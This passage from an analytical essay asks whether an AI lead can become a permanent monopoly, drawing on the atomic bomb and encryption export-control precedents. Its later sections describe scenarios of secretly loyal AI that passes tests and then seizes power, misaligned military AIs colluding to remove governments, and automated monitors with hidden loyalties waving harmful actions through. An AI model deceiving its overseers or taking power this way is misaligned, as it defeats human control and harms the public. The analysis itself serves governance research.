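(R − V) / n ≥ F, or n ≤ (R − V) / F

With R at 10, V at 5 and F at 1, up to five companies can survive. Competition would lower prices and reduce that number. If F rose to 5 and nothing else changed, only one could survive. The number of survivors therefore depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of competing in it. Goldstein and Salib probably set that cost too low. Epoch AI finds that laboratories use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs, and that research is the main reason they aren't yet profitable.

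Their better argument is that a leader pays heavily for a small advantage that soon disappears. Followers can skip some of that research. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion would cost $250 million to match after 16 months and $125 million after two years. More compute also brings diminishing returns. If performance rises with the tenth root of compute, a developer with a tenth as much compute gets 79% of the performance (0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.79), and doubling performance takes about 1,000 times as much compute.

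Another argument for expecting a monopoly is that developers of popular models collect more user data, which helps them improve their models faster and attract more users. Goldstein and Salib answer that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems they design themselves. They admit that user data could become important again as AI systems take on more practical work.

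In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) warn that the market for AI models could tip towards one company, and that companies could use their control of chips or cloud services to gain an advantage in models. They accept that the leading companies compete fiercely, but see large economies of scale and scope, meaning that a company's average costs fall as it makes more and as it uses one model for many products. Goldstein and Salib object that this and similar analyses were written before reasoning models and DeepSeek's success. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud services are more concentrated, but leave them out of their own analysis. Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains models, and it rents compute to Anthropic, a rival. A supplier in that position could restrict a rival even if anyone with enough chips could train a good model.

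Since 2025, several companies have led in AI models and followers have caught up within months, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view of models. But this record doesn't show what would happen if training costs rose another hundredfold, or if AI began to speed up its own development. Companies can also become powerful despite competition. In one of Goldstein and Salib's scenarios for 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1% as profit, because rivals hold their prices down. The four together might be able to deny the world access to AI, though no single one could.

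### Models that outsiders never test

All these measures of the lead depend on models that outsiders can test. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Epoch AI's table, for example, marks a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no score. If a company kept each new model to itself for three months, a public lag of four months would mean open-weight developers were seven months behind its best work. The gap would be smaller if those developers delayed their releases too.

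Restricted models have a similar effect. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It warned that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag can't be used to predict whether they will repeat those jumps. Open-weight models that are four months behind the models of February 2026 could be much further behind Mythos.

Withholding a model from the public should also protect it from distillation, because rivals can collect answers only from models they can access. A company would have to weigh that protection against lost sales. Suppose a public release would earn $1 billion a month for four months, until rivals catch up and competition removes the profit. If selling only to chosen customers doubled the lead to eight months, those customers would have to bring in $500 million a month to match that. But distillation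 seems to explain only part of rivals' progress, so a restricted release may extend the lead by much less. A company that sold no access would need investors willing to pay for its data centres, or a way to profit from its own use of the model.

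## The American atomic monopoly and export controls on encryption

Every attempt to control advanced AI is recent and unfinished, but two older American attempts to keep a technology from others have ended. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it tried to keep uranium away from everyone else. From the Second World War until 2000 it restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The bomb depended on scarce material, as AI training depends on chips, whereas encryption software, like model weights, was easy to copy.

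### Buying up the world's uranium

The bombs of 1945 used enriched uranium or plutonium, which is made from uranium, so the United States and Britain had set up the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to buy rights to uranium ore around the world. In 1945 the Trust persuaded Belgium, which ruled the Congo and its rich mines, to grant it exclusive rights. According to the Nuclear Museum, the American bomb programme hid such costs from Congress by sending tens of millions of dollars through the personal bank account of its head, General Leslie Groves.

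Groves also chaired the Trust. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) estimated that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the output of countries then producing uranium. He put the group's share of large, low-grade deposits that miners might develop if cost didn't matter at only 35%, with the Soviet Union and Argentina holding the rest. He considered complete control impossible and expected Soviet ore to stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

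Stalin did disregard them. Steury reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that the United States had nearly all the ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1–2%. A ton of uranium takes two tons of the rich ore but 50 to 100 tons of the poor ore. That difference might have deterred a company, but not a government that thought its survival was at stake. China has made a similar choice with AI chips, accepting SMIC's low yields rather than going without the chips.

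### How long people expected the monopoly to last

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Most forecasters had expected it later. The first three forecasts in the table come from Steury, and the other two come from a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010).

| Forecaster | First Soviet bomb expected | How much too late |
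|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, October 1946 | 1950–1953 | 4 months to 4 years |
| CIA, July 1948 | most probably mid-1953 | nearly 4 years |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | by January 1951 | about 16 months |
| US Joint Chiefs of Staff | mid- to late 1950s | at least 5 years |
| Groves, to Congress | after 20 years | at least 15 years |

Five days before the test, the CIA repeated its forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953. The forecast was wrong partly because the CIA used uranium to measure Soviet progress. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3–5 tons a year. Such calcium could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to produce 60 tons of metal.

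At that rate, the uranium that analysts thought the Soviet Union had would have run out in under four years. They trusted the prewar geological surveys and decided that the programme was going badly, but the Soviet Union was already mining deposits in the Urals that they didn't know about. An analyst who judges China's AI progress by its legal chip imports could make the same mistake.

Monitoring the tests themselves worked better. The National Security Archive describes an interim detection network that was operating by spring 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the explosion within days, but the monopoly had already ended by then.

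### Spies and other sources of help

Insiders shortened the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb. Lobner notes that the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimated that without espionage the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb until 1951 or 1952. If he is right, the monopoly might have lasted six or seven years, and spies shortened it by up to three.

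Steury lists other help the Soviet Union got without spying. The United States published information about its programme after the war, and German scientists went to work in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists also knew for certain that a bomb could work, much as OpenAI's release of o1 showed its rivals that reasoning models could work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas.

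The American lead in hydrogen bombs looks even shorter, though its length depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. That device was a different and much weaker design, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb of the American type until November 1955, three years after the United States.

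### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly, on certain conditions. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* points out that the Soviet Union would have had to admit intrusive inspectors in return for a promise that the United States would eventually scrap its bombs. After scrapping them, the United States would still have had the people who knew how to build them.

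Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to Hatz's review, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) identifies other causes of failure, including Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Negotiations dragged on until 1949, when the Soviet atomic test removed most of what the United States had to offer.

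Later nuclear controls had more support. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Treaty members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. Hatz cites an argument that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both benefited from keeping the bomb from other countries.

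In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the newest, North Korea, first tested one in 2006. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have them, because many relied on American protection or didn't want to pay for a bomb. The treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear power, which gave them a reason to accept inspections. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have given up much more and received much less in return.

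### Encryption as a munition

After the war, the US government classed all encryption as a munition, whatever its purpose. Exporters needed a licence for each product and customer. The State Department decided whether to grant it, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. They worked for a computer company that wanted looser rules, so they had little reason to exaggerate the policy's success. During most of that time, few private customers wanted strong encryption, and the controls cost American companies little.

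When demand grew, the government tried to permit weak encryption while restricting strong encryption. A key of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, and an eavesdropper can try them all. In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A personal computer could try them all in about a month. A 56-bit key has 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many possibilities, so the same computer would need about 5,500 years.

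Officials could enforce export controls on encryption by reviewing software companies' products, without watching millions of users. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of its products, so many Americans also got the weak encryption meant for export.

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, undermined this system in 1991 by releasing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press meanwhile published the program as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it.

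In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted messages with a strong 80-bit key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of the key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and read the messages. The government adopted the design as a standard, but few people bought it. Foreign customers had no reason to choose a product that let American agencies read their messages, just as they have little reason to choose an AI chip that the US government can switch off.

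### What ended the encryption controls

The government began allowing freer exports of 56-bit products in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption. In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced much broader changes, which took effect in January 2000. Companies could export most retail products after a single review, whatever the key length. Products for government customers and large communications networks remained under tighter control.

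By the early 1990s, strong encryption was so easy to copy that export controls could no longer keep it from determined foreigners. The controls lasted almost nine years after the encryption program PGP appeared, and they still slowed ordinary use, because most people use whatever comes with their software and encryption protects a conversation only if both sides have it.

Foreign competition meant the controls did more harm to American companies, because buyers who wanted better security could go to European or Asian ones. In 1998 the United States persuaded its partners to exempt from controls only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Then a report to the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, and European governments became more eager to protect such communications. In June 2000 the European Union announced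 free trade in encryption among its members and close partners. The United States matched this within weeks, but it had already made its main concession that January.

Commercial pressure best explains the timing of that concession. When Gore made his announcement, a bill to loosen the controls had already passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. He was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have removed its power to decide. The Defense Department also wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, and its suppliers were unlikely to make that software secure if they couldn't export it.

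The courts added to the pressure but never permanently struck down the controls. In the main case, described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, doctoral student Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code counts as speech, and in 1997 that the rules violated the First Amendment. She suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed.

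An appeals panel agreed with her in May 1999. That ruling was still in place when Gore spoke, and the government may have wanted to avoid a final defeat. The court withdrew the opinion on 30 September to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could do so. Bernstein challenged the new rules and lost in 2003 because he lacked standing, the right to bring the case.

The growth of the internet strengthened all four pressures at once, so no one can measure each separately. The atomic monopoly ended when a rival built a bomb, while the United States was still benefiting from being the only country with one. The government, by contrast, relaxed its encryption controls because enforcing them was reducing sales and political support too much.

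### Chips compared with fissile material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a treaty under which countries that verifiably follow safe practices could buy large numbers of chips. Chips should be easier to control than nuclear products in one respect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that each type of product on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. But chips aren't radioactive, so border officials can't find them with the detectors they use for uranium.

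Chips also age much faster than plutonium. A bomb's worth of plutonium remains enough for a bomb for thousands of years, whereas a stock of chips that stops growing soon becomes a small part of the world's compute. But old chips can still train a particular dangerous model, and better algorithms keep reducing the number needed. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites a rate at which that number halves every eight months. At that rate, 1,000 old chips could do what had taken 64,000 four years earlier (2^(48/8) = 64), a period as long as the atomic monopoly.

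Civilian use also makes AI chips hard to control. Inspectors can tell ordinary reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by how enriched it is, but the same AI chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming processors have as much computing power as 33 H100s. An agreement that covered tens of AI chips would therefore have to cover gaming hardware too. *Small models, big threats* (2026) says that MacBooks, which export controls don't restrict, can run many advanced smaller models.

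### Model weights compared with encryption code

Gomes argues that open weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because anyone can distribute them instantly. A stolen bomb design has limited value without fissile material, whereas stolen weights are already a finished model.

Even so, a large model is harder to use than PGP, which ran on an ordinary personal computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $600,000 at the H100's release price. A criminal group could afford that or rent the chips. Chip controls can still limit wider use of a copied model, a backup that encryption controls lacked.

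Models also go out of date. A good encryption program can protect messages for decades, so a foreign user had to copy it only once. Someone who relies on stolen models needs a new one every year or so to stay close to the frontier. But a model, unlike a program for encrypting messages, is useful even if nobody else has it. Slowing ordinary adoption, as the United States did with encryption, would therefore do less to prevent misuse by one capable group.

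Hosted models differ from both the bomb and encryption because their owners can sell access without handing over the models, so neither precedent is a good guide. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest satellite navigation as another. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia, China and even America's European allies responded by spending tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe's Galileo began offering services only in 2016, so the United States kept much of its power over European users for years after Europe decided to replace GPS.

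## Could a large enough lead in AI enforce itself?

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and open-weight AI models have recently trailed closed ones by months, which suggests that rivals will keep catching up with whoever leads in AI. But a lead in AI might grow if AI systems can design better AI, search for spies and replace disloyal researchers, none of which an atomic bomb could do. The owner of such systems might pull further ahead each year, and might need so few people that disloyal insiders no longer mattered.

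### Replacing the people a ruler needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. It considers AI far more capable than today's, which could outperform top human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

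A head of state could demand that military AI systems obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to deploy robots that are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but not told clearly which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that soldiers might have refused. A plotter wouldn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

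The head of an AI company might take a less visible route:

1. He replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders them to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor.
4. The armed forces buy the systems, which behave well in tests.
5. The systems seize power when he gives the order.

Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought considers this deception basic and easy to discover. Training a model this way also takes a lot of technical work, so an executive would struggle to do it today without staff noticing.

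A small group could also keep the best AI for itself, so that competitors couldn't distill it. If AI did the research, a company could dismiss most of the people who now need access to its best model, leaving fewer to leak secrets or join a competitor. Forethought adds that a leader could prolong a temporary lead by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

These scenarios show how control could become much more stable, but they don't show how likely that is. All of them require AI that doesn't exist yet, and the first two also require governments to deploy it widely.

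### A model of feedback and leakage

A simple model shows why a lead that has always leaked away might stop doing so. It is an original illustration with invented numbers. Let G be the leader's advantage over its rivals, in points on some index of AI capability. Each year it changes by

a + bG − λG

Here a is a fixed advantage, such as having more chips. The feedback b is how many points each point of lead adds in a year, because the leader has better AI to do its research. The leakage λ is how many points rivals recover for each point of lead, through copying, theft and hiring.

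If feedback, b, is smaller than leakage, λ, the lead settles at a/(λ − b). With a at 6, λ at 3 and b at 1, that is 3 points. If b rises to 4, feedback exceeds leakage and the lead grows without limit. The table starts each case with a lead of 3 points.

| Feedback (b) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10 | 12 |
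| 4 | 18 | 60 | 175 | no limit |

We can't tell from the size of today's lead how close b is to λ. A lead also settles at 3 points if a is 3 and b is 2, but that leader is much nearer the threshold. It could cross the threshold without improving its AI if it kept its models private and so cut λ from 3 to 1.5. So past leakage is a poor guide to the future if feedback or secrecy is increasing.

The model treats b as constant, though research may get harder as a leader advances. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) allows for this by dividing the strength of feedback by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When this ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. The ratio can fall below 1 again as research gets harder, so an acceleration may be strong but temporary. The time it takes to build each new model also limits the speed of the acceleration.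 A temporary acceleration could still have permanent effects if the leader disarmed its rivals before the acceleration ended.

Burtsev also shows that sharing improvements between laboratories can make the whole field accelerate even if no laboratory could do so alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a ratio of 0.7 from its own work and gains 0.4 from the other's. Their combined progress has a ratio of 1.1, so it accelerates. The gap between them has a ratio of 0.3 (0.7 − 0.4), so it shrinks. Very fast progress in AI is therefore not enough for a lasting lead; the leader must also stop its advances from helping others.

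Ajeya Cotra argues in the blog Planned Obsolescence that faster progress widens the gap in ability even if rivals stay the same number of months behind. At roughly the recent pace of one index point a month, a four-month lead is 4 points. If AI made research ten times faster and rivals remained four months behind, the lead would be 40 points. She thinks a company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers could soon have AI that nobody else could defend against.

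### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much AI contributes to its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

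The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.

Tests of individual skills show rapid progress too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is easier than deciding what to investigate.

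### Whether the feedback sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Such acceleration would not necessarily widen a lead, since several companies could accelerate together. But a leader whose AI does little to speed up its own further development is unlikely to pull away from rivals through self-improvement.

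Their calculation follows one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index through three steps:

1. The better model raises the laboratory's effective research effort by a fraction x.
2. More effort produces better algorithms. Both research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
3. Better algorithms raise capability. Tripling their efficiency adds about 7 points, which makes the return on a small increase x about 6.5x points.

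The acceleration sustains itself if the original point produces more than one new point:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, or x > 0.15

Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given no help, the gain would be about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), less than the 15% required.

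They expect the fourfold figure to be too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham, found similar problems with the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and with Anthropic's reasoning from the results.

The rate may also have risen above this average recently. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the rate is probably increasing. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite an Anthropic comparison in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

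Later evidence suggests that progress has sped up but doesn't show why. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both findings can be true, because extra chips and staff could account for part of the increase. In the simple model, such resources raise a rather than b.

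METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. It concluded that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models, but that progress could speed up further. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic removed a lot from the published report, partly to avoid showing competitors how to go faster, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions.

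No company has yet pulled far ahead of its competitors. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely used index. So far, leakage seems stronger than feedback, at least for models that outsiders can test. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that information about automated research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic has said it will give outside evaluators about as much access as its employees have. If other companies did the same, an unusually large private lead would be harder to hide.

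### Sabotage by rivals

A state that saw a competitor approaching permanent dominance might not wait. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rivals would sabotage such a project whether they expected it to succeed or to lose control of its AI, because either could threaten their survival. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a series of increasingly severe measures:

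- Spies find out what the project is doing.
- Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt its training data or disrupt its training runs.
- Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power of its data centres.
- Missiles destroy the data centres or their power plants.
- The rival threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Burying a data centre wouldn't fully protect it. Hackers and insiders could still reach it, and rivals could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would also take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

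The main weakness of this deterrent is that a rival has to recognise the danger in time. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not that AI has taken over the research inside. CSET also expects an extreme acceleration to be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the project became dominant, and 20 from retaliation if it attacked the project. It has reason to attack only if it thinks the chance of dominance is above 20%. It might reach that conclusion too late, or reach it wrongly and start a conflict over a harmless project.

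Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on how they would respond and by allowing inspections. AI inspectors could examine a project's code and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets. But each government would have to trust the inspecting AI.

One successful attack might not be enough. In the simple model with b at 4, an attack that cut the lead from 18 points to 3 would gain the rival only a year. The rival would have to attack repeatedly, or destroy enough chips to weaken the leader's research for longer. Foreign sabotage also offers less protection against a coup at home, which another government might not foresee or might even welcome.

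Nuclear weapons give the weaker side another defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes dominance that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a monopoly that overcomes it. To overcome deterrence, the leader might need to find all its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or reliably shoot down the rival's missiles. A lead in software alone wouldn't provide either ability, though it could speed up the design of weapons that might.

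### Electricity, chips and factories

Even an AI that did all its own research would need data centres, and other people could withhold what is needed to build and run them. An American leader in AI would still depend on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and local consent to build. Citing The Economist, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years.

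Compute could also limit the feedback itself, because some better algorithms help only when a developer has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If T is 100, doubling A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A any further achieves nothing until T grows. A leader that automated its research would then still have to wait for chips.

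Those who think a lead in AI could enforce itself can reply that better AI earns money, which buys more chips. AI could also eventually replace workers in power stations and factories. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots that match people at every task would need significant technical progress. Until then, a leader's dependence on suppliers gives others time to respond. That time helps only if the suppliers are willing to stop supplying the leader, and a government that has seized power could force those in its own country to continue.

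### Many AI systems bargaining under law

Widespread ownership of capable AI might also prevent a lasting monopoly. In most areas of life, no single person, company or country holds nearly all the power. AI systems with different goals could trade and settle disputes in court, as people do. Fighting destroys resources and risks defeat, so even a strong AI might gain more from a bargain. If AI systems learned to combine into a single bloc, they would probably do so gradually, and people could intervene before the bloc became too strong.

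This works best while the systems are roughly equal. Law restrains a powerful actor only if others can enforce it, and an actor far stronger than everyone else could ignore a judgment or rewrite the rules. In Hirshleifer's terms, strong feedback makes the contest more decisive. A ruler may also want power for its own sake and reject a bargain that would make him richer. Several AI systems offer little protection if they work together against people. Cotra suggests that misaligned AI systems (those with goals their makers did not intend) in the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate to remove both governments, even if their goals differed.

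She proposes two rules to keep power dispersed. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check that they complied. In the simple model, the first rule raises leakage and lowers the leader's private feedback. But it would also make dangerous models more widely available, which Anthropic was trying to avoid when it restricted Mythos 5. Cotra acknowledges that close competition also leaves companies less time to make their systems safe.

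### The loyalty of AI enforcers

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI still has to trust the AI. Suppose a crackdown needs 100 human commanders, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). If 100 copies of one AI model replace them, and there is a 2% chance that the copies all refuse together and otherwise they all obey, the chance that all obey is 98%. The real difference would be smaller because commanders influence one another. But AI could still remove much of the protection that comes from many people making separate decisions.

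Failure would also be more complete, because every copy of the AI could turn against the ruler at once. A ruler who wanted to stay ahead would have to keep replacing his AI with better models. If each year's model had a 2% chance of being disloyal, he would have a 55% chance of avoiding a disloyal one for 30 years (0.98³⁰). He could lower that risk by keeping an old model he trusted, but only if no rival was catching up.

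Forethought warns that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on misaligned AI, which could help him take power and then seize it for itself. He would lose control, but the public would not regain power. The danger may deter a cautious plotter, but not one who wrongly believes his AI is loyal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to accept a substantial risk of losing control of AI if they think they would otherwise fall behind a rival.

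Monitoring can catch some disloyal behaviour by AI agents, but AI already does most of the monitoring. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they were carried out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. If a monitor had the same hidden loyalties as the agents, it could let harmful actions through.

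Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. If one supplier has a 5% chance of selling systems secretly loyal to one person, a military that relies only on that supplier has a 5% chance of being captured entirely. With three independent suppliers, each providing a third of the force, the chance that at least two are compromised and loyal to the same person is below 1%. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. Splitting the force therefore helps only if the uncompromised two-thirds can stop the compromised third, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.
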